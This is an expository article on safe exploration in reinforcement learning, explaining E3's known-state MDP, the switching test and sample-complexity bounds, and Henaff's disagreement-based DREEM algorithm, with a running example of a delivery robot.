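# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning with separate exploration and exploitation phases

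## The learning problem and what a guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Because it isn't given the right answers, it has to spend some of its time exploring, or taking actions to find out what they do, and the rest exploiting, or taking the actions that look best given what it has learned so far.

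Most reinforcement learning algorithms mix exploration and exploitation throughout. In a smaller family, the agent explores until a test shows that its model of the environment is accurate enough, and from then on it uses that model. The best-known of these is E3, which Kearns and Singh published in 1998 with a proof that the agent ends up acting almost as well as possible. The proof does not address safe exploration, which is about what happens before then, while the agent is trying actions precisely because it does not know what they will do.

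### A robot in three rooms

The proofs describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

For example, a delivery robot might work in a building with a hall, a corridor and a storeroom, in that order. The state is the room it is in. In each room it can stay or move on. Staying in the hall charges the battery and earns a reward of 0.3 per step. Staying in the storeroom to sort parcels earns 1 per step, and nothing else earns a reward. Moving on from the hall always works. The storeroom door sticks, so moving on from the corridor works 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot in the corridor. Moving on from the storeroom takes it back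 to the hall.

A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. The return is the total reward over a run, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps over which reward counts. The horizon can change which policy is best. With three steps, starting in the hall, a robot that heads straight for the storeroom has an expected return of 0.8, because it has an 80% chance of being there for the one step left for sorting. A robot that sits on its charger collects 0.9. With four steps, heading for the storeroom is better, with an expected return of 1.76 compared with 1.2 for sitting on the charger.

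Planning means computing the best policy for a given MDP. The standard method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last step (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*). With one step left, the storeroom is worth 1, the hall 0.3 and the corridor 0. With two left, the storeroom is worth 2, the hall 0.6 and the corridor 0.8, because the robot has an 80% chance of getting from the corridor to the storeroom, which will then be worth 1. With three left, the corridor is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.76 and the hall 0.9. With four left, moving on from the hall is worth 1.76 and staying is worth 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, so the robot moves on.

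### Why the agent must explore, and why chance is not enough

A real robot has to estimate these numbers, and the estimates make up its model of the environment. Suppose it has tried the sticky door five times and got through twice. It then estimates the chance of getting through at 40%, so a trip to the storeroom looks worth only 1.04 over four steps, and the charger looks better. If the robot always follows the best policy in its model, it never tries the door again and never finds out that it was unlucky. About one robot in seventeen would have luck that bad in its first five tries, and each of them would lose 0.56 on every later run. So the agent has to keep taking actions that look worse until it has enough data to rule out this sort of error.

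The easy way to explore is to act at random now and then. An epsilon-greedy agent does this with some small probability and otherwise takes the action that looks best. That would rescue the unlucky robot, but it works very badly when the reward lies at the end of a long sequence of correct choices.

Langford's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs*, present the standard example as a "key lock", in which the states form a chain. In each state, one action leads to the next state and every other action leads back to the beginning. Only the last state has an action that earns a reward. If the chain has ten steps with two actions per step, and each run lasts ten steps, an agent that acts at random has to guess right ten times in a row, so a run succeeds with probability (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024. With twenty steps, the probability is below one in a million. In the version that Foster and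 Rakhlin use, a wrong action ends the run, and the number of runs needed to find the reward by acting at random again grows as 2^H, where H is the number of steps.

An agent that recorded where each action led would need at most eleven runs to solve the ten-step chain. On each run, it would follow the part it had already worked out and then try an untested action at the first unfamiliar state, guessing wrong at most once per state. A random agent that learns only from rewards discards this information. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), which traces the lock back at least to Koenig and Simmons, makes the point for Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action directly, without building a model. Until the agent happens on the right opening sequence, every reward is zero and its estimates do not change. More generally, according to *Success Probability of Exploration*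 (2016), Whitehead proved in 1991 that with epsilon-greedy exploration, the expected number of observations is exponential in the number of steps to the goal.

The chain is a worst case, though. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies structural properties of MDPs under which random exploration followed by exploitation needs a bounded number of samples, and links them to some benchmark problems on which simple methods succeed. Foster and Rakhlin, who wrote a book on deliberate exploration, concede that the practical importance of such exploration "remains unclear".

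An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of steps or runs in the real environment that it needs to meet its guarantee. Theorists look for algorithms whose sample complexity is polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A and the horizon H, since exponential sample complexity is impractical for all but very small problems. Langford uses the key lock to show that any algorithm with a guarantee like that of E3 must take on the order of H × S × A actions to explore. This is infeasible in an environment with billions of states, and he concludes that large problems need more or different assumptions.

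### Two kinds of guarantee

Algorithms that explore first and exploit afterwards usually come with a guarantee that, after a specified number of samples, the final policy's expected return is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. This is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. For the robot with four steps, where the best expected return is 1.76, ε = 0.1 accepts any policy worth at least 1.66. The δ allows for unrepresentative data, such as a door that happens to stick three times out of five.

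A common variant limits the number of mistakes instead. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) uses Δₖ for the gap between the best achievable expected return and the expected return of the policy in run k. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes, meaning runs with Δₖ > ε, stays below a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

The other usual guarantee bounds the regret, which is the sum of the gaps over the whole run of learning:

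R(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

A useful bound grows more slowly than T, for instance like √T, so that the average loss per run shrinks towards zero.

Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve both slowly growing expected regret and a finite PAC bound at small ε on every problem, even if the problem is only a repeated choice between two options with unknown payoffs. To keep expected regret low, the agent must keep returning to the worse-looking option forever, in case the early data were misleading, but a finite PAC bound limits the number of these visits. An algorithm that stops learning once its policy is good enough gives up low regret for a PAC bound, and it may stay ε/2 below the best policy in every later run.

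A user can learn little from either guarantee about harm during learning. Regret is a sum of losses, so ten runs that each lose 1 count the same as a thousand runs that each lose 0.01. Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where a doctor would want to distinguish rare severe complications from frequent minor side effects. They show that an algorithm with an optimal regret bound may still give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients. A PAC bound limits the number of bad runs but not how bad they are, so a run in which a robot stands idle counts the same as one in which it drives down the stairs. Dann and colleagues propose Uniform-PAC, which caps the number of mistakes at every size at once. This is an improvement, but the cap on the largest mistakes is still a polynomial in the size of the problem, which is too weak when even one such mistake is unacceptable.

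These sums also leave out harm unless someone has written it into the reward. The theory usually scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no run can lose more than H. Wrecking the robot then counts only as losing the reward from the rest of that run.

### Resets

That accounting works because the wrecked robot is back in the hall for the next run. Most of the theory assumes episodic learning, in which the agent's experience is divided into episodes of H steps. Each episode begins with a reset, a fresh draw from the same distribution of starting states, whatever the agent did before. Resetting a simulator takes no effort, but somebody has to carry a real robot back upstairs. In *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, Nguyen and Cheng (2023) count the reliance on resets among the main reasons why reinforcement learning has had few uses outside simulation. They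 ask for an agent whose regret and total number of resets both grow more slowly than the time it spends learning.

Resets rescue a stuck agent, and they also help it learn. *Leave no Trace* (2017) shows both effects in simulated control tasks. In some tasks, a robot arm can knock a puck out of reach or a walking robot can jump off a cliff, and the agent then stays stuck until it calls for an outside reset. In another task, catching a ball in a cup, no mistake is irreversible, but an agent that ran without resets still failed to learn the catch when the ball started below the cup. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports that random resets speed up Q-learning in small grid worlds, and by more than they speed up an otherwise identical agent that searches at random without learning. Resets therefore contribute to good results from episodic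 training even when the agent never needs rescuing.

At the other extreme, the agent has a single long trial with no resets. In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) study a robot that must complete a task under these conditions without human help, such as retrieving an object from a damaged building. They found that algorithms designed for episodes often struggle here because they are slow to recover from unfamiliar states. The researchers also assume that the agent can in principle recover from any mistake. This assumption fails in an environment with traps, which are states that the agent cannot leave and from which good return is impossible.

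### Three meanings of "safe exploration"

Reinforcement learning researchers used the phrase "safe exploration" before AI safety researchers did. It appears in the titles of Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) and Pecka and Svoboda's *Safe Exploration Techniques for Reinforcement Learning* (2014), an overview of the field. Its use as a named problem in AI safety dates from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which explains that exploring means taking actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well, and that outside a video game those consequences may destroy the agent or trap it. The standard remedy at the time was to hard-code an escape manoeuvre, such as making a robot helicopter gain altitude whenever it comes too close to the ground. That works if the designers can list everything that might go wrong. The ten-step chain requires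 a more sophisticated method that follows one coherent exploration policy over many steps, and the paper warns that such methods could do more harm than random actions.

Researchers have not agreed on what "safe" means here. Yamagata (2024) notes in an overview of safe and robust reinforcement learning that the terms are ambiguous in both definition and use, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists at least five definitions. Three meanings matter most for algorithms that explore first.

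- **The agent never enters a forbidden state.** People label states as safe or unsafe, and the agent must stay out of the unsafe ones. The robot must never enter the stairwell.
- **Expected harm stays within a budget.** Each step carries a cost of harm as well as a reward, and the expected total cost must not exceed a fixed amount. An MDP with this second signal is a constrained MDP. The robot may scrape some door frames, up to a limit.
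- **The agent never loses the ability to recover.** Wherever exploration takes it, it can still get back. The robot must not let a self-locking door close behind it.

A policy can meet one of these and fail the others. A robot that locks itself in an empty cupboard has entered no forbidden room and damaged nothing, but it can't get back. A robot that breaks a vase and then drives home was still able to return, but it caused damage. If the designer assigns a penalty of 100 to a fall down the stairs, a budget of 1 permits a 1% chance of that fall, whether or not the robot would survive it.

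Moldovan and Abbeel define the third meaning precisely. An exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy that brings the agent home with probability at least δ from wherever it is when recalled. Here δ is the probability of success, unlike in a PAC guarantee, where it is the probability of failure. The paper also shows why a list of safe states cannot replace this definition. In one of its examples, two policies start with the same action and pass through the same state, but the first is safe at level 0.8 and the second is certain to end in a state the agent cannot leave. The shared state is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, because safety depends on what the agent does next.

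In another of their examples, an agent that has not finished learning considers two models of its environment equally likely. Both contain a way home from the place it wants to visit, but the way home is up in one model and down in the other. A return route certainly exists, but the agent would have to guess its direction.

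## Known states and the E3 algorithm

An agent that can't tell whether home is up or down, as in the last example, needs to know which parts of its model are reliable. E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit) decides this state by state. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, relies on its estimates where the counts are high enough, and treats everything else as unknown. Kearns and Singh presented the algorithm at a conference in 1998 and gave the full version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002).

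Most guarantees before E3 held only in the limit of infinite experience. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, a timeline of the field, lists a 1994 algorithm by Fiechter as the precursor. Fiechter's agent could request a reset at any time, whereas E3 learns from one unbroken run. The number of steps E3 needs is polynomial in the number of states N, the planning horizon T, the largest reward, 1/ε and 1/δ. The agent must be able to observe which state it is in, and there must be few enough states to keep a separate count for each.

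### Balanced wandering

When the agent arrives in a state it doesn't yet know, it takes the action it has tried least often there, breaking ties at random. Kearns and Singh call this balanced wandering. The agent records the average reward in each state and, for each action, how often each next state followed. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough, the state becomes known, and the agent no longer uses balanced wandering there.

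This already solves the problem of the unlucky robot that gave up on the sticky door. Five tries are far too few to make the corridor known, so the robot would keep alternating between staying put and trying the door on every visit to the corridor, and its estimate would gradually rise towards the true figure.

If m visits make a state known, then N(m − 1) + 1 steps of wandering must make at least one of the N states known, because otherwise each would have had at most m − 1 visits. After N × m steps of wandering, every state is known. The steps don't have to be consecutive, so the count carries over if the agent stops wandering and resumes later.

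Balanced wandering is a problem in an environment that can damage the agent, because a state becomes known only after the agent has tried every action in it, and the rule for choosing actions ignores rewards. If one of the robot's options in the corridor were to drive down a staircase, the corridor would stay unknown until the robot had driven down the stairs about as many times as it had tried the door. The algorithm would keep choosing the stairs even if the first few falls damaged the robot.

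### One state for everything unknown

Suppose the hall and the corridor have become known but the storeroom has not. The agent builds a smaller MDP, the known-state MDP, which keeps the known states, their rewards and the transitions between them. Every transition to an unknown state leads instead to a single extra state, which gives zero reward and which the agent cannot leave. Staying in the hall still gives a reward of 0.3, and moving on from the corridor leads to the extra state 80% of the time. The storeroom has zero value in this MDP, even if the robot has already sorted parcels there.

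The agent has only estimates of the probabilities in this MDP, so it works with an approximate copy. It runs dynamic programming on the copy twice, without taking any steps in the real environment.

- **The exploitation plan** collects as much reward as possible over the next T steps. Kearns and Singh assume that rewards are never negative, so a reward of zero for the unknown is the worst case, and the plan earns at least as much in the real environment as in the known-state MDP. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Note 9* presents E3 with costs instead of rewards and gives the extra state the highest possible cost, which makes the pessimism easier to see.
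- **The exploration plan** uses the same probabilities with different rewards. The extra state now pays the maximum and every known state pays zero, so the best plan is one that gets the agent to an unknown state quickly.

When the robot is in the hall with four steps left, the exploitation plan is to sit on the charger and collect a total reward of 1.2. The exploration plan is to move to the corridor and try the door up to three times, which gets the robot into the storeroom with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

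The exploration plan ignores everything the agent has learned about rewards. It treats a known state with a terrible reward the same as the charger, and if the quickest way to an unfamiliar room passes through a place where the robot has scraped its wheels a thousand times, the plan takes that route. Its only aim is to reach unknown states, which only the exploitation plan treats pessimistically.

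### How accurate the model has to be

Both plans are only as good as the estimates behind them. Kearns and Singh work out how good the estimates need to be in the Simulation Lemma. Let G be the largest return possible in T steps. If every reward and every transition probability in the model is within α of its true value, where α is of order

(ε / (N × T × G))²,

then the T-step return of a policy in the model is within ε of its T-step return in the real environment, from every starting state.

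The square comes from how the proof handles rare transitions. If a transition's true probability is one in a million, an error of one in a hundred thousand is small in absolute terms but makes the transition look eleven times as likely as it is. Kearns and Singh therefore choose a cutoff β and treat transitions with probability below β separately. Each state has at most N of these, so over T steps the agent crosses one with probability at most βNT, and paths that do so contribute at most βNTG to the return. For the more common transitions, an error of α is a relative error of at most α/β, which compounds over T steps to about Tα/β.

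A low cutoff reduces the first error and increases the second. Setting β = √α makes both errors shrink in proportion to √α, which must then be of order ε/(NTG).

The visit count follows from ordinary statistics. The error in an estimated frequency shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tries, so an accuracy of α takes about 1/α² tries. Substituting the value of α gives the number of visits that make a state known:

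m of order (N × T × G / ε)⁴,

multiplied by the variance of the rewards and by log(1/δ). The fourth power is thus two squares, one from the cutoff for rare transitions and the other from sampling.

The simulation lemma bounds the difference in one policy's value between two MDPs, but the agent chooses a policy using its model and follows it in the real environment. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the chosen policy's real value is below the best policy's by at most twice the lemma's bound, because the model may underestimate the best policy's value and overestimate the chosen policy's, each by at most that bound.

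Textbooks now usually state the lemma in terms of the total error in each next-state distribution, ε_T, which is the sum of the absolute errors over all next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, a reward error of ε_R and a horizon of H steps, the usual bound on the error in the return is

ε_R × H + ε_T × H(H − 1)/4.

The second term grows with the square of the horizon because an error early in the run affects every later reward. Lobel and Parr found that this bound is too pessimistic over long horizons. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh ε_T of probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. With ε_T = 0.1 and 100 steps, the bound is 247.5, although no return can exceed 100. Their replacement,

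H − (1 − ε_R) × (2/ε_T) × (1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H),

comes to about 80, and they give a pair of MDPs whose returns differ by exactly the most their method allows. One contains a state that pays 1 forever. In the other, the same state has a small leak, so that at each step there is a chance of ε_T/2 of slipping into a state that pays nothing.

The better bound would help E3 only a little, though, because the algorithm needs small errors, and Lobel and Parr prove that the old bound is the best possible linear approximation for errors near zero. If the return over ten steps may be off by at most 1, the total error in each next-state distribution can be about 0.044 under the old bound and about 0.047 under the new one.

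### The Explore or Exploit Lemma

With accurate estimates for the known states, the agent still has to decide which of its two plans to follow. Kearns and Singh prove that at least one of them is always worth following. Take any set of known states and any starting state among them. Then at least one of these statements is true:

- Some policy has a T-step return in the known-state MDP within ε/2 of the best T-step return achievable in the real environment.
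- Some policy reaches the extra state within T steps with probability greater than ε/(2G).

The proof needs only a way of sorting paths.

1. Take the best T-step policy in the real environment, and call its expected return V. List every path it might follow and separate the paths that stay among the known states from the paths that leave at some point. V is the sum of what the two groups contribute, with each path's return weighted by its probability.
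2. A path that stays among the known states has the same probability and the same rewards in the known-state MDP as in reality. The policy's return in the known-state MDP is therefore at least as large as the contribution of the staying paths.
3. If the policy's return in the known-state MDP is V − ε/2 or more, the first statement is true and the proof is finished.
4. If it is less, the staying paths contribute less than V − ε/2, so the leaving paths must contribute more than ε/2.
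5. No path is worth more than G. To contribute more than ε/2 between them, the leaving paths must have a total probability greater than ε/(2G). The same policy reaches the extra state of the known-state MDP with that same probability, so the second statement is true.

The agent doesn't need to find this best policy. The exploitation plan does at least as well within the known-state MDP, and the agent uses the exploration plan to leave the known states.

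For the robot, with ε = 0.1 and four steps, G is 4 and the threshold is 0.1/8, or 1.25%. The best policy earns 1.76, all of it on paths that enter the storeroom, so the same policy earns nothing in the known-state MDP. The robot's best option in that MDP is the charger, which earns 1.2. This is 0.56 less than the best policy earns, so the first statement is false. The robot can leave the known states with probability 99.2%, far above the threshold.

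The only thing the proof assumes about the unknown states is that their rewards lie between zero and the known maximum. The lemma therefore holds in every MDP, but for the same reason the agent can't use it to tell an unexplored storeroom from an unexplored stairwell.

### When to stop exploring

Kearns and Singh first describe a version of E3 in which the agent knows the best achievable return in advance. Whenever the agent reaches a known state, it compares the expected return of its exploitation plan with this value. If the two are within ε/2, the agent exploits, and otherwise it explores. The agent therefore stops exploring once it finds a near-optimal policy, even if half the environment is still unvisited.

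But the best achievable return is rarely known in advance, so the practical version of E3 uses the lemma in reverse. In its switching test, the agent computes the probability that its exploration plan reaches an unknown state within T steps. If this probability is above ε/(2G), the agent follows the exploration plan. If not, the second statement of the lemma is false, so the first must be true, and the exploitation plan is close to the best possible. The agent needs only its own model, ε, T and G for this calculation. The lemma uses half of the tolerance ε and leaves the rest for errors in the estimates.

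The threshold works because an unknown region that the agent can reach with probability p can add at most p × G to its expected return. Suppose the hall has a hatch that opens once in a thousand tries. The robot has about a 0.4% chance of getting through it in four steps, so the region behind it can add at most 0.016 to the robot's expected return. With a tolerance of 0.1, the robot can ignore the hatch as far as reward is concerned. If the hatch opened once in fifty tries, the robot would keep trying it without knowing whether it led to a second storeroom or a lift shaft.

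A plan lasts at most T steps. If it takes the agent into an unknown state, the agent drops the plan and goes back to balanced wandering. If the T steps run out in a known state, the agent runs the test again from there.

Strehl and Littman (2008) point out in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* that this sort of test makes an algorithm more complex. To determine when it has learned enough, the algorithm may have to estimate the value of its own policy, and they cite E3's two models as an example. They see no reason to require this if only the agent's behaviour matters, but where learning and acting really are separate phases, they recommend a guarantee that treats them separately. R-max, a later algorithm, needs only one plan, in which unknown states give the maximum reward.

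### What the theorem promises

Without episodes, there is no obvious point from which to measure return, and Kearns and Singh use two measures.

One measure of a policy's performance is its average reward per step over a long run. Under this measure, T is the time a policy needs for its average reward to settle close to its long-run value. Kearns and Singh illustrate this with an environment that has only one action. The agent starts in a state that gives no reward, and at each step it has a small chance, Δ, of moving to a state that gives a large reward forever. The long-run average is high, but the agent will typically wait about 1/Δ steps before it receives any reward. No learning algorithm could shorten the wait, so Kearns and Singh compare E3 only with policies that settle within T steps. If the right T is unknown, the agent can run the algorithm for T = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the total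 number of steps is still polynomial.

For average reward, the theorem covers everything the agent collects, including during exploration. E3 meets this guarantee by exploiting for long enough that the rewards from exploration hardly affect the average. This works however low those rewards are, provided the agent can still reach the good states.

The other measure is discounted return, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ below 1. T is then roughly 1/(1 − γ) times a logarithmic factor, because later rewards add little to the return. Under this measure, the agent stops as soon as the test favours exploitation and outputs the exploitation plan. The PAC guarantee applies to that plan from the state where the agent stopped.

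Strehl and Littman explain that the guarantee applies to the final state instead of the first one because discounting gives the most weight to the earliest steps, when the agent knows least, and it cannot make up for those losses later. Kakade (2003) observes in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee also covers only that one state. If there are states the agent cannot leave, it may be in one of them when it stops.

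### How many steps it takes

Consider an environment with ten states, a horizon of ten steps, rewards of up to 1 and a tolerance of ε = 1, with the return measured as a sum. The largest possible return, G, is 10, so the agent may fall short by a tenth of the maximum, which is fairly lenient. The agent keeps exploring as long as its chance of reaching an unknown state in the next ten steps is above the switching test's threshold of 1/(2 × 10), or 5%.

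N × T × G/ε is 1,000, so each estimated probability has to be accurate to about one part in a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a state becomes known after 1,000⁴, or 10¹², visits. The constants in the proof would multiply this by tens of thousands. A robot taking one action per second would need more than 30,000 years to make 10¹² visits to a single state. A simulator running a million steps per second would need about twelve days. Measuring return as an average gives the same figures, because G falls from 10 to 1 and the equivalent tolerance falls from 1 to 0.1.

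The agent also spends time travelling to unknown states. In the worst case, each ten-step attempt succeeds only one time in twenty, so the agent travels for about 200 steps to get one step of balanced wandering. Kearns and Singh bound the total number of steps in the discounted case by m × (N × T × G/ε) × log(N/δ), again before constants, so the total grows as the fifth power of NTG/ε. Small changes to the problem have a large effect:

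| Problem | Threshold | Visits per state | Total steps, without the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 10, T = 10, ε = 1 | 5% | 10¹² | 10¹⁵ |
| Twice as many states | 5% | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Half the tolerance | 2.5% | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Twice the horizon | 2.5% | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |

Doubling the horizon costs the most because it also doubles G.

These figures are upper bounds on what the proof requires, not forecasts of how long an agent would take. Kearns and Singh wrote that they made "no serious attempt to minimize" them, since they only wanted to show that a polynomial bound exists. They expected a practical implementation to do considerably better on natural problems but conceded that the bounds were far too large to support a claim of practical relevance.

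Later work confirmed that much of the required exploration came from the proof. *Faster Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning* (Domingo, 1999) replaced E3's exploration phase with a sampling method that adapts to the data and obtained a much smaller worst-case bound. Kakade required each next-state distribution to be accurate only in total, instead of entry by entry, which reduced the visit count to order N × T²/ε² for returns scaled to at most 1. In the example, this lowers the count from 10¹² to 10⁵, again before constants and logarithms.

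Other researchers kept the division into known and unknown states but changed how it works. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes two examples, Metric-E3 and PAC-EXPLORE. Metric-E3's bound depends on the number of small regions needed to cover the state space instead of the number of states. PAC-EXPLORE closely resembles E3 but uses confidence bounds that are more efficient in practice.

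Even so, people have rarely run such algorithms with the settings that the proofs require. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) reports that algorithms with this type of guarantee often explore too much and earn little reward for a long time. Their inventors seldom published experiments, and usually tuned the parameters when they did, which voids the guarantee. An agent that calls a state known after fifty visits may perform well, but the lemma no longer justifies its test for switching between exploration and exploitation.

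### Exploring everything first

Kearns and Singh point out that the version of E3 that uses a switching test, rather than knowing the best achievable return, always explores every state it can reach in a reasonable amount of time before it does any exploitation. Better constants would not change this, and for an agent that might come to harm, it matters more than the step counts. The version that knows the best achievable return visits the whole environment only in the worst case.

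The test does not depend on the value of the exploitation plan. Suppose the robot is in the storeroom, earning the maximum reward of 1 per step, so no other room can be better. If an unvisited room is within reach, the probability of getting there is still above the threshold, and the robot leaves to explore it. It gives up reward and takes on whatever risk the room holds, with nothing to gain.

A designer could fix this case by checking whether the exploitation plan's return is within ε/2 of G, since no policy can earn more than G. The check would rarely help, because in most environments the best achievable return is well below G. For example, in the four-step problem that starts in the hall, the robot can earn at most 1.76, while G is 4. Until the robot has explored, it can't rule out that going through an unopened door would let it earn 4.

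Kearns and Singh suggest a more balanced variant for practical use. When the agent reaches a known state, it follows the exploration plan with a probability that falls over time, such as 1/t after t steps, and otherwise follows the exploitation plan. Unlike an epsilon-greedy agent, it explores by following a multi-step plan to reach an unknown state. Kearns and Singh say that the variant still finds a near-optimal policy in polynomial time and may collect much more reward along the way. The exploration plan is unchanged, so the agent still takes the fastest route to an unknown state when it explores.

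## Switching when the candidate models agree: DREEM and Neural-E3

E3 treats a state as known only after many visits. When a robot sees through a camera, the light changes or someone moves a parcel, and no two images match exactly. The robot therefore never visits the same state twice, and no state becomes known.

Henaff (2019), in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, kept E3's two phases but did away with the counts. The agent starts with a large set of candidate models, each a complete description of what actions do in the environment, and repeats a loop:

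1. Among all available policies, find the one for which two of the candidates make the most different predictions.
2. If the difference is greater than ε/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, follow that policy in the real environment for n episodes.
3. Discard every candidate whose predictions don't fit the new data, and return to step 1.
4. If the difference is ε/|A| or less, pick any remaining candidate, compute its best policy and stop.

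Henaff analysed the version called DREEM (Disagreement-led Elimination of Environment Models). The agent knows the reward for each state and only has to learn how its actions change the state. The proof assumes that the true model is among the candidates and that the agent can solve the planning problems in steps 1 and 4 exactly.

### Disagreement and misfit

Suppose the agent follows a policy π for h − 1 steps and then takes one action at random. Each model M gives a probability, P_M(s, a, s′), that the agent is then in state s, takes action a and ends up in state s′. The disagreement between two models at step h is the total difference between these probabilities:

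D(π, M, M′, h) = Σ |P_M(s, a, s′) − P_M′(s, a, s′)|

The exploration plan is the policy on which two of the remaining candidate models disagree most, summed over all H steps. The agent finds it by simulating the candidates, which takes no steps in the real environment.

For example, the delivery robot might have two candidate models, one in which the storeroom door opens 80% of the time and another in which it opens 40% of the time. If the robot sits on its charger, both candidates predict the same outcome, so the disagreement is zero. If it goes to the corridor, it randomly either stays put or tries the door. The candidates agree about staying put. For trying the door, the second candidate gives the storeroom 0.4 less probability than the first and the corridor 0.4 more, a total difference of 0.8. The average disagreement over the two actions is therefore 0.4. This exceeds the threshold,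 which is 0.05 when ε = 0.1, so the robot sets off for the door.

In the four-step problem, the algorithm keeps returning to the door until the remaining candidate models' estimates for it agree to within about one percentage point. An error of that size changes the expected return by only 0.014, so the test is much stricter here than the tolerance requires.

Disagreement doesn't tell the robot which candidate is wrong. For that it needs the misfit, which compares a model with the true environment, M*:

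W(π, M, h) = E[ Σ |P_M(s′ | s, a) − P_M*(s′ | s, a)| ]

The sum is over next states s′. The average is over the states s that π actually reaches after h − 1 steps and the random actions a taken there. In the corridor, the 40% candidate has a misfit of 0.4, and the 80% candidate, which is correct, has a misfit of zero.

The agent can't compare whole distributions if it sees each state only once, so it compares averages. A test function assigns a number to each transition, such as 1 if the new image contains shelves and 0 if it doesn't. For each function in a finite collection, the agent calculates the average that a candidate predicts and the average in its n episodes. The largest gap between the two is the candidate's measured misfit. DREEM discards any candidate whose measured misfit is above a small limit, φ, at any step.

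As in E3, the exploration plan ignores reward. If one candidate predicts that a dark opening is a staircase and another predicts a ramp, they disagree strongly, and the robot drives through the opening n times to find out. The plan is safer in one way than balanced wandering, which tries every action in every state. If all the candidates predict a fall, they don't disagree, so there is no reason to send the robot there. But the misfit is an average over random actions, so the agent has to take some to measure it, and a robot beside a staircase might then drive down it anyway.

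### Either useful exploration or a near-optimal policy

Henaff's first lemma shows that following a policy on which two models disagree reveals an error in at least one of them. If D(π, M, M′, h) is greater than α, then at some step up to h, following π reveals a misfit greater than α/(4|A|H) in at least one of the two models.

Two different predictions can't both be right, and the proof gives a lower bound on the error. Each model can be wrong about where π leads in the first h − 1 steps or about the last step. If either model has a misfit above α/(4|A|H) at an earlier step, the bound holds. Otherwise, each model's earlier errors account for at most α/4 of the disagreement. The last step must then account for at least α/2, so at least one model has a misfit of α/4 or more there. The bound is divided by H because small errors add up over the steps, and by |A| because the misfit averages over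 all actions, while the policy might always choose the one action that the model gets wrong.

The second lemma is DREEM's version of the Explore or Exploit Lemma. As long as the agent never discards the true model, at least one of these statements is true in every round:

- The exploration policy exposes a misfit greater than ε/(4H²|A|²) in one of the remaining candidates.
- The agent stops and returns a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible.

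If the total disagreement is above ε/|A|, then the disagreement at one or more of the H steps is above ε/(H|A|), which by the first lemma implies the misfit in the first statement. If the total is ε/|A| or less, no policy can make any two remaining candidates disagree by more than that. One of them is the true model, so every remaining candidate predicts nearly the right return for every policy, and the agent doesn't need to know which one is true. The threshold again contains |A| because the disagreement under a random last action can understate the disagreement under the policy's own action by a factor of up to |A|.

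Henaff's proof of the second statement has a small gap. The chosen candidate may undervalue the best policy and also overvalue its own, as in Lobel and Parr's result on the simulation lemma. The proof bounds the first error by ε but omits the second, and including both would give a total of 2ε. Henaff's lemma is still correct because each error is at most ε/2. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, shifting probability between states changes the expected reward by at most half the total difference in probabilities.

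### How many rounds it takes

The third lemma shows that each round removes far more than one candidate model when the environment has a simple enough structure. The first two lemmas would be of little use if rounds removed candidates one at a time, since there could be a billion of them.

Imagine a table of misfits at step h, with a row for every policy and a column for every model. The table may be enormous, but its rank can be small. The rank is the smallest number d for which d numbers can describe each policy, and d numbers each model, so that every entry is

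W(π, M, h) = u₁(π)v₁(M) + u₂(π)v₂(M) + … + u_d(π)v_d(M).

In an MDP with few states, u can be the probability that the policy visits each state, and v the model's average error in that state, so the rank is at most the number of states. The rank can also be small when there are infinitely many states. If the images from the robot's camera depend only on which of the three rooms it is in, plus random noise, the rank is at most three, although no image ever repeats. Henaff also shows that the rank is low in factored MDPs, where the state consists of many variables and each depends on only a few others. In these MDPs, the rank is at most the number of parameters needed to describe the transitions.

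The d numbers make each remaining model a point in d-dimensional space, and the exploration policy a direction in that space. If the agent hasn't stopped, the second lemma guarantees that some model lies far out in that direction. After the round, the only models left are those with a small misfit under the policy, which lie in a thin slice around the centre. Henaff draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the points and shows that each useful round cuts its volume to at most three fifths. The volume also has a lower limit, because the agent can't distinguish between models whose misfits are smaller than its measurement error. With one ellipsoid for each step of the episode, the number of rounds is at most

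H × d × log(β/2φ) / log(5/3), where φ = ε/(24H²|A|²√d).

Here d is the largest rank at any step, and β limits the size of u and v. Ignoring the logarithm, the number of rounds grows linearly with d.

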